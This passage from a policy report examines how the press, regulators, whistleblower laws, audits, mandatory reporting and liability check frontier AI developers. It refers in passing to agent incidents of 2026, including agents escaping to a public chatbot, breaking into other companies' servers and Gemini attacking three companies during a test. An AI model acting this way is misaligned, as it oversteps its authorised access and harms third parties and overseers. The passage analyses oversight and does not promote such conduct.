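Several publishers behind the exposures described earlier now sell material to OpenAI. The Financial Times agreed a licence in April 2024. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal in May 2024 that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media announced its agreement a week after Vox's second article on OpenAI's exit papers, and the Washington Post announced one in April 2025.

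A publisher that receives such payments has a reason to soften its coverage of the company paying it. But the Financial Times had been OpenAI's partner for almost a year when it reported that the company had sharply cut its testing time. The other cases are weaker evidence of independence, because Vox and the Post published their critical articles before their owners had signed, and the Journal's sharpest reports concerned Meta and Google. The Financial Times article shows that a licence doesn't always prevent critical coverage, but nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to commission.

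*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. AI licences could bias coverage in the same way, though perhaps less strongly, because a developer bound by a contract of several years can't withdraw its money after one critical story as easily as an advertiser can. It could still decline to renew. No comparable study of AI licences appears to exist, so for now they are a conflict of interest without a demonstrated effect.

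Some publishers instead stand to gain if an AI developer looks bad. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and its case could benefit if judges think badly of the company. This doesn't make its reporting on OpenAI false, just as a licensing deal with OpenAI doesn't make the Financial Times' reporting timid.

Foundations and charities fund some of the most specialised coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, publishes the newsletter Transformer and places early-career reporters in newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes its own newsletter on the AI Act. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) covered complaints that the Commission was enforcing the act too slowly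 and with too few resources. The complaints were newsworthy, but covering them also suited the institute's campaign.

A donor who never sees a draft can still influence coverage by paying for reporting on one subject rather than another. Reporters funded by people who worry about catastrophe will probably write more about catastrophe than about wages or copyright. This doesn't necessarily make their reporting less accurate, and readers can sometimes check its accuracy themselves. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the system card for its new model mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Anyone could check that claim by reading the system card, regardless of who had paid for the article.

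Reporters also depend on the companies for interviews and advance briefings. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke on the record to the Journal about GPT-6.1 Astra, and a newspaper that expects more such interviews has a reason to avoid hostile coverage. The Journal's report on Gemini shows that a paper can still publish a story a developer would rather keep quiet. The risk is real, but no developer is known to have punished a reporter by cutting off access in the episodes described so far.

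### Regulatory capture and political pressure

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A gift or a job offer from the industry shows only that capture is possible. Proving it would require a decision that favoured the industry and evidence that the industry's influence led to that decision.

The British government has many ties to AI developers that could lead to capture. In October 2026 it founded an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect and treat disease, and contributed £100 million. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* also lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser.

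The lab will be an independent non-profit and won't regulate anyone, but a government that wants these contributions to continue may be reluctant to annoy the contributors. There is no public evidence that the government has softened a decision for them. That same month, Narayan was preparing to say that developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

The AI Security Institute faces more direct pressure because it needs the companies' goodwill to do its work. It had already published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 when the public learned that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1. No evidence connects the two, and American policy may fully explain why the institute did not get the model. But a tester without a right of access has to consider that it could lose access whenever it prepares to publish a bad result, even if no developer ever threatens it.

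In Washington, testers face pressure from politicians as well as companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the American centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

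The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress asked why. The loss to the public is established, but its cause is unclear. Either orders from above or a staff shortage would explain it. OpenAI had meanwhile urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is evidence against the company wanting a weak tester. But a developer may prefer one cooperative federal body to several state regulators.

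A different conflict of interest concerned David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI adviser. Transformer reported in December 2025 that the New York Times had examined how the two roles overlapped. Sam Altman and other technology executives defended him, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce called the Times article "strategic sabotage". Sacks later left the post but joined the president's council of technology advisers. Holding investments in an industry while shaping its rules is a conflict whatever the adviser's motives, but it doesn't establish that Sacks changed any rule to benefit himself.

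The evidence on lobbying is stronger. Perrigo (2023), in Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents in which OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way, and it included several other changes OpenAI had sought. This comes close to showing that OpenAI's lobbying had an effect, and falls short only because other companies wanted the same changes and legislators could have reached the same view by themselves.

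Developers and their executives also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. But legislators don't always do what the industry wants. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws while large technology companies were pressing for a single national rule.

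### The charge of moat digging

A company can also lobby for regulation to burden its rivals. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned against this in September 2026, calling it "moat digging". He was responding to Dario Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards.

The argument for an antitrust waiver is that some coordination that would improve safety is impossible without one. If every developer would rather test for longer but none dares to do so alone, they need an agreement, and antitrust law makes companies nervous about agreements with competitors. Amodei also asked for outside evaluators with permanent access to the developers, and those evaluators could notice if the companies used their meetings for something else. Support from his rivals Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis doesn't settle the matter, because a slower pace might protect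 their companies from newcomers.

The cost of complying with safety rules gives Ferguson's charge only limited support. If the reports, staff and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.025 per cent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 1 per cent for one with $500 million and 10 per cent for one with $50 million. A flat rule would therefore take up a share of revenue 400 times as large at the smallest company as at the largest. But SB 53 requires a safety framework and regular risk assessments only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller ones must still publish a report on each new model, report incidents and provide a channel for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks and audits from some companies with much lower revenue, but only if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company at that minimum, $5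 million is about 1.5 per cent of average annual AI spending.

Limits on open-weight models would protect the leading developers much more, because free models compete directly with the ones they sell. In July 2026 Dean Ball predicted that the Trump administration would decide its best strategy was to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Sacks replied that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused Ball of promoting regulatory capture. Ball answered that he was making a prediction and not speaking for OpenAI. He thought the most capable open-weight models were becoming too dangerous to national security for anyone to distribute, but said he didn't like this conclusion.

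Both sides could be right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also enrich an incumbent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who defended the open models, had an interest too, which he acknowledged when he said that free AI should be great for chips. Asking whether a narrower rule would achieve the same safety is a better test than examining anyone's motives. Requiring tests of any open-weight model above a certain capability, unlike a ban on all such models, would leave room for competitors that pass. No frontier safety law has yet demonstrably kept a newcomer out of the market, but most are less than two years old.

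### Protecting people who speak up

Insiders can close part of the information gap even if reporters and regulators get no more official access, because they have already seen the evidence and know how to interpret it. They also take a considerable risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, was reportedly fired in April 2024 for leaking. Two months later, the New York Times covered the employees' open letter, and Platformer found only one specific complaint in the article. Some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

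California and the EU have since given legal protection to different groups of whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act.

| | SB 53 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work |
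| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The company's internal channel or a public authority |
| Talking to the press | Not covered | Covered under certain conditions |

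A covered employee in California who suffers retaliation can sue the developer and ask for a court order against it while the case continues, as National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) explains. This remedy is stronger than those in the rest of SB 53, since only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights.

The narrow definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem. A programmer who sees an agent break into another company's server isn't covered if safety incidents are not part of her job. California's general labour law may give her some protection, since it covers employees who report suspected illegality to the government, but dangerous conduct is often legal. Irregular's staff, who ran the test in which Gemini attacked three companies, were not Google's employees.

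Whether SB 53 protects an employee depends partly on whom the employee tells. The Washington Post's sources on the rushed tests of GPT-4o included people whose work would probably bring them under the law today, but it wouldn't protect them for speaking to the Post. It might not protect them for going to the attorney general either, unless they reasonably believed that the haste created a catastrophic danger or broke the company's published framework. Exit agreements like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the state, but SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from forbidding its staff to talk to reporters.

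The EU directive still protects a whistleblower who goes to the press if either of two conditions is met. The first is that she reported the breach to an authority that did not take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. The second is that she reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with it or could not protect her from retaliation. In both cases, she needs reasonable grounds to think that what she discloses is true.

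This protection is broad on paper, but the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries. Most frontier developers do much of their work in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco fired by her American employer would have great difficulty relying on the directive. The Commission has also set up a confidential online channel for tips about AI companies, which ABC News describes. Its confidentiality may protect that researcher better than the directive does, as long as few enough colleagues knew what she knew.

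There are legitimate reasons to send employees to an authority before a newspaper. A leaked document can reveal how to get around a model's safeguards or where a company stores its weights, and an official can keep such details secret while investigating. An employee may also misunderstand what she has seen. The EU's rules take these concerns into account but give her another option if the authority does nothing. In California, she may never learn whether the authority has acted, because the attorney general's office doesn't normally confirm or deny its investigations. If she then goes to a reporter, SB 53 doesn't protect her.

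## Whether the two checks make up for each other's weaknesses

An employee who goes to a newspaper because the attorney general has done nothing is using one external check to make up for the failure of the other. On a hopeful view, journalism and regulation work this way in general:

1. Reporters can find out what a developer has not disclosed, but they can't compel it to do anything.
2. Regulators can compel a developer, but they often don't know what it has done.
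3. Regulators act on what reporters publish, so together they achieve what neither could alone.

### How well the premises hold

Reporters mostly uncover things that someone inside a company already knows and is willing to tell them. They were the first to disclose only one of the seven agent incidents of 2026, partly because the developers often took weeks to notice the incidents.

Whether regulators can compel a developer depends on where they are. The European Commission has far stronger powers than California's attorney general, but even the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' intrusions.

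The third premise is the weakest. An article can prompt officials to ask questions, but they can seldom use it as proof. A reporter who has promised anonymity won't name her source, and a court can't question a source it can't identify. The regulator has to gather the evidence again, usually from the developer, and show that the conduct broke a law. When the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time, SB 53 was not yet law and the AI Act's duties on the most capable models had not taken effect, so officials could not enforce either.

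Regulation sometimes helps outside watchdogs, too. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because OpenAI had published its framework and safety report.

Even when regulators act on press reports, they punish only some of the breaches that reporters expose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporters expose 40 per cent of breaches and regulators punish half of those. Only 20 per cent of breaches then lead to a punishment, unless regulators also find some themselves.

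### Why a regulator would enforce at all

The hopeful argument rests on the assumption that regulators want to act. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It uses evolutionary game theory, like the media-only model described earlier, but its players are users, developers and regulators, who all pursue their own interests. A regulator in this model could be a private audit firm to which a government has delegated enforcement.

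A regulator in this game gains b_R whenever a user adopts an AI product, because adoption brings in its funding. Enforcing the rules costs it c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it a further v. In the basic version, users can't tell a diligent regulator from an idle one, so both receive b_R. If x is the share of users who trust AI products and y the share of developers who make safe ones, a regulator that enforces does better than an idle one by

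−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and raising the punishment for developers doesn't help, because nobody is left to impose it.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they caught, which could produce a cycle. With the values used in one set of simulations, and if all users are trusting, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers comply, regulators catch too few offenders to benefit from enforcing, so they stop and unsafe products return.

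The second remedy was to have users adopt products only when the regulator had a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses the payoff b_R, so when developers are already safe, enforcing is worthwhile if b_R exceeds the cost of enforcement, c_R. In the simulations, where b_R was 4, this worked when c_R was 0.5 and mostly failed when it was 5. But Alalawi and colleagues assumed that users knew each regulator's reputation. They suggested that a later model could add academics and commentators who inform users.

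### A game with four players

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presents that later model. It adds a "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders, who also act in their own interests. One member of each group takes part in each round.

| Player | Choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigate or guess | b_I for a correct recommendation | c_I to investigate; c_w for a wrong recommendation |
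| User | Follow the recommendation or never adopt | b_U from a safe product | A reduced benefit, or a loss, from an unsafe product |
| Developer | Make a safe or an unsafe product | b_P if the user adopts | c_P to make the product safe; u if punished |
| Regulator | Enforce or stay idle | b_R if the user adopts; a reward for catching an unsafe developer | c_R to enforce; v to punish |

The researchers compared two versions of the game. In one, commentators investigate developers, and users who follow an investigation adopt only safe products, so developers choose safety as long as c_P is less than b_P. Regulators then have nobody to punish, so they receive b_R whether or not they enforce, and each can save c_R by not enforcing.

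A state in which all four groups do their jobs is therefore unstable. Regulators stop enforcing, while commentators still investigate, users still follow them and developers still make safe products. The press then replaces the regulator instead of helping it. This does no harm while the reporting is accurate, but if investigations stopped, users would have neither check until regulators found a reason to start enforcing again.

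In the other version, commentators investigate regulators and recommend AI products only when the regulator is enforcing. An idle regulator then loses the gain from adoption. Full cooperation is stable if three conditions hold:

1. Oversight costs regulators less than they gain from adoption (c_R < b_R).
2. Safety costs developers less than the punishment for doing without it (c_P < u).
3. Investigating costs commentators less than p × (b_I + c_w), where p is the chance that a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong.

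The third condition comes from comparing a commentator's two choices. Investigating earns b_I − c_I. Guessing earns b_I if the guess is right and loses c_w if it is wrong, which happens with probability p, so it earns (1 − p)b_I − p × c_w on average. Investigating therefore earns p(b_I + c_w) − c_I more than guessing. If guesses were nearly always right, p would be close to zero and nobody would investigate.

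Balabanova and colleagues set p at 0.5 and, in much of their analysis, c_w at 1. With these values, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive reward, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the reward is above 9. Their list of parameters defines p as the chance of being wrong, but one passage of the text defines it as the chance of being right. The payoffs use the first definition, and the discrepancy doesn't affect these results because both chances are 0.5.

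Stability means only that nobody gains by changing course alone once everyone cooperates, not that a society will reach that point. If users are worse off with an unsafe product than with none, a state in which nobody investigates, adopts, enforces or develops safely is also stable in both versions of the game.

Weak penalties produce a different failure when commentators investigate regulators. Suppose the penalty is smaller than the cost of making a product safe, but users get a small benefit even from an unsafe product. If enforcing is still worthwhile for regulators and investigating is still worthwhile for commentators, it is stable for commentators to report truthfully that regulators are enforcing the rules, for users to adopt products because of those reports, and for developers to make unsafe products and pay the fines. A newspaper that praised California's attorney general for collecting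 every penalty under SB 53 could mislead readers in the same way, because those penalties may cost a developer much less than delaying a launch.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game. In each run, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large took all four roles. Each player read a list of payoffs and chose between "Option A" and "Option B" in a single round. The simulated regulators mostly stayed idle, even when commentators were investigating them. The researchers say this conflicts with their theory.

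The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The paper's sample prompt, for the version in which commentators investigate developers, sets the cost of enforcement at 5 and the regulator's gain from adoption at 4. If the other runs used the same values, the theory would also predict idle regulators. Either way, language models choosing options from a table are weak evidence of how officials behave.

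### What the model leaves out

The four-player model does not test the third premise of the hopeful argument. In the model, commentators inform users but never pass evidence to regulators, and a regulator that pays for enforcement needs no help to catch every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts. The model therefore leaves out the problem the press is supposed to solve, which is that regulators have powers but lack information.

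The model also leaves out how hard it can be for reporters to establish the facts. In the model, a commentator who pays c_I always learns the truth, but a newspaper can spend months investigating a developer's testing and still not know whether the tests were adequate. Like the media-only model, this one omits harm to people who never chose the product.

The first condition for full cooperation looks doubtful for real regulators because it requires them to gain when people adopt AI. Balabanova and colleagues suggest that this gain, b_R, comes from taxes on AI sales or larger budgets. But the European Commission's AI Office doesn't lose its funding when people stop using ChatGPT. If it gained nothing from adoption, b_R would be zero and the condition could never hold. A regulator that did gain would have a motive to approve whatever sold well.

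The condition makes more sense if b_R stands for anything an official loses by appearing idle, such as votes, promotion or a minister's support. California's attorney general is elected, and an article about laws he hasn't enforced could lose him votes. On this reading, reporters can strengthen regulation by covering the regulators, even when they learn nothing new about the developers.

There may be room for more press coverage of regulators. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), a study of how American agencies use scientific research, cites work from 1986 that found press attention to regulatory policymaking generally sparse. AI regulation, however, has had plenty of coverage since. Reporters counted the AI Office's staff and asked European cybersecurity agencies whether they had access to Mythos Preview. Such stories need little technical skill, and reporters can often get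 the facts from public bodies, which have fewer trade secrets than developers.

Real newspapers can investigate developers and regulators at the same time, which the model doesn't allow. Alalawi and colleagues concede that their own version also does not fully capture the race between developers. A developer that fears losing its lead may gain more from skipping a test than any fixed payoff reflects.

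### When both checks wait for the same disclosure

Two checks catch much more than one only if they miss different breaches. Suppose reporters and regulators each catch 40 per cent of a developer's breaches. If they catch breaches independently of each other, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of them, so together they catch 64 per cent.

Now suppose that neither can catch anything until the developer discloses some first fact, which it does half the time. After a disclosure, each catches 80 per cent of breaches. Each still catches 40 per cent overall, so anyone who judged them separately would notice no difference. Together, however, they catch only

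0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 48 per cent.

| Invented case | Independent checks | Checks that need the same disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 40% | 40% |
| Two checks | 64% | 48% |
| Three checks | 78% | just under 50% |

A third check of the same quality helps a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second, where every check depends on the same disclosure. If only half of all breaches are disclosed, even perfect reporters and regulators could catch no more than half. Raising the disclosure rate to 75 per cent would let the original two checks catch 72 per cent of breaches, even if neither improved.

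The agent incidents of 2026 fall between the two cases. Most of what the public and the Commission knew about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came from those companies, but Hugging Face and the Wall Street Journal each made an incident public before the developer did. Victims, insiders and reporters who test products themselves can all provide the first evidence of a breach without the developer's consent, though each group misses some breaches.

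Journalists and regulators can also overlook the same problems because each group takes cues from the other. After a summer of headlines about escaped agents, officials asked developers about such escapes, and their questions led to more headlines. A developer that had neglected its tests for biological weapons risks during those months would have been less likely to face scrutiny for it from either group.

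### Does coverage lead to regulation?

Reporters could also help regulators by persuading legislators to give regulators more power. Theories of agenda-setting hold that the news media influence which problems the public and politicians consider important. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on these theories and describes news coverage as key to exposing the risks of AI systems. It cites earlier research which found that coverage can influence public opinion.

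Some evidence from outside AI suggests that officials respond to press coverage. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* cites a 2002 study in which growing press attention to an agency led regulators to produce immediate responses. An immediate response is not necessarily effective, since an agency can respond to bad coverage by issuing only a press release.

It is hard to tell whether press coverage of AI leads to regulation or results from it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which studies Sweden after the launch of ChatGPT, describes earlier research in which coverage surged around major breakthroughs and policy debates. If parliamentary debates prompt articles, coverage and regulation will rise together even if the coverage doesn't influence legislators. A breakthrough can also lead to both more coverage and more regulation.

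An informal analysis compared worldwide news coverage of AI from 2015 to 2025 with Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events, to help disentangle the two checks. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month. The same period had the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data, so alarming stories are unlikely to fully explain the increase.

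Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the volume of coverage didn't improve predictions of regulation. Searches predicted more favourable coverage (p = 0.006), but favourable coverage didn't predict searches (p = 0.905). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least as strong as the first about 0.6% of the time, and one at least as strong as the second about 90% of the time. This suggests that journalists followed the public's interest more than they led it.

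The tests could not establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether laws, coverage and new models simply increased together. At the stated rates, the whole period contains only about 50 regulatory events, too few to detect a modest effect. Search data also miss the readers who matter most here, such as a minister's adviser who may read an investigation and start work on a bill without searching for anything.

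*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT became popular. Its success probably influenced them more than any reporter's exposé did, although they learned about ChatGPT partly from the news.

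None of this evidence concerns enforcement. The analysis counted regulatory events, and a legislature that passes a law because of public excitement may lose interest before anyone has to apply it.

### Audits that use non-public material

Better reporters and better-funded regulators would still depend on what developers disclose. An alternative is to put someone inside the company who reports to people outside it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information so that they can check developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards.

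The auditors would see how a developer trains its models and allocates computing power, read the records of its decisions, and interview staff. Reporters needed insiders to check OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, but an auditor with that access would not have. The audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, so a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by delaying a release.

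Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
- Level 2 involves more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
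- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

For the next few years, a developer determined to deceive its auditors might succeed. But an honest company can also overlook a danger or convince itself to launch too early, and a level 2 audit could uncover either problem.

To keep up with the speed of AI development, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions. Those conclusions would lapse once the assumptions no longer held. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are much less frequent.

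Audits could supply what the third premise lacks. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. A regulator with the full report would have evidence from a named expert who had seen the records. A reporter could compare the summary with what the company had told customers. If only the board received the full report, regulators would be little better off than without an audit.

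Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government inspectors because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models. They also want to avoid concentrating all oversight in one institution. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. The AI Office has had difficulty recruiting, which supports their first reason.

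The main objection is that an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. The accountants who approved the books of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, failed to prevent two of the largest corporate scandals of recent decades. Brundage and colleagues cite both as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier auditing would be especially vulnerable because there are few frontier developers. If an auditor had five clients of equal size, offending one could cost it a fifth of its income.

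Several protections have been proposed to keep auditors independent of the developers that pay them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposals also include urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would remove the developer's power to dismiss the auditor.

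Audits can also become box-ticking exercises. An auditor may confirm that a company has a procedure for stopping a dangerous test run without asking whether anyone would dare to use it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would let auditors choose their own methods and measures, which makes audits harder to game but harder to compare.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but people who have tried to test these models from outside are also well placed to know what access they lacked. The proposal mainly concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private, which is a narrower scope than its title implies.

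### Mandatory reporting

A government can also require developers to report what they know. California and the EU already do this to some extent, but Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report a wider range of information: safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, their safeguards, and incidents, including near misses.

Including near misses in incident reports would probably add many events that SB 53 leaves out, such as an OpenAI agent's escape to a public chatbot in September 2026. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses because the same fault may cause a crash another day.

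Governments would receive the most information under this scheme, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to see its rivals'. Regulators would therefore no longer have to wait for a developer to announce something, but journalists still would, because reporters and the public are not among the recipients.

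Kolt and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. For example, a company that doesn't test whether its model can help make a biological weapon has no alarming result to report.

A duty to test would reduce this problem, and the AI Act already imposes one on providers of models with systemic risk. But a company could still satisfy that duty with an easy test, so an independent auditor would have to choose the tests or judge whether they were hard enough.

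Developers may also report inaccurately, by mistake or on purpose, and officials may not understand the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and more money for the agencies. The money is at least as urgent as the penalties. If every company sent a weekly list of near misses, an agency as short of specialists as the AI Office could overlook the one report that mattered.

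Developers will report more frankly if the reports can't embarrass them, and Kolt and colleagues would allow reports to other developers and outside experts to omit the company's name. But the press can penalize a company only by embarrassing it, so confidentiality gives regulators more information while reducing reporters' influence. This is worthwhile only if the regulator acts on what it learns. Publishing the reports after a fixed delay, once the company had repaired any security flaw, would preserve some of the frankness and some of the press's influence.

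### Liability

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, offers a way to uncover information without relying on an official or a reporter. People who sue a developer can obtain its internal documents through the court, and they have a personal reason to persist even if an agency has other priorities or an editor loses interest.

Insurers could begin even earlier, because a company that covers a developer's losses will want to know about the developer's safeguards before anything goes wrong. Some insurers currently exclude harm from AI altogether, partly because they have too little information to set a price, according to Brundage and colleagues, who argue that audits could provide it. An insurer could then charge a careless developer more before any harm occurred.

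The main objection is that fear of lawsuits encourages secrecy. An engineer who writes that a safeguard is weak may be creating the best evidence against her company, so its lawyers may ask her to raise such concerns by phone instead. Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosing safety information could increase a developer's legal exposure. They suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for safety research and audits done in good faith, but without preventing injured people from bringing claims.

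The effect of the safe harbour depends largely on how a legislature words it. If it shielded companies from liability for any danger they reported, a developer could tell the government about a serious flaw, release the model anyway and owe its victims nothing. A narrower rule would let victims sue over the harm but not use the report as evidence. They would then have to prove the same facts from other documents, which the company might have deliberately avoided creating.

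A lawsuit also needs a claimant who has suffered damage and knows who caused it. The operators of the Australian Medicare website didn't know that anyone had broken in until OpenAI told them, and a near miss injures nobody. Courts would never see the records of such events, so only an audit or a duty to report could reveal them.
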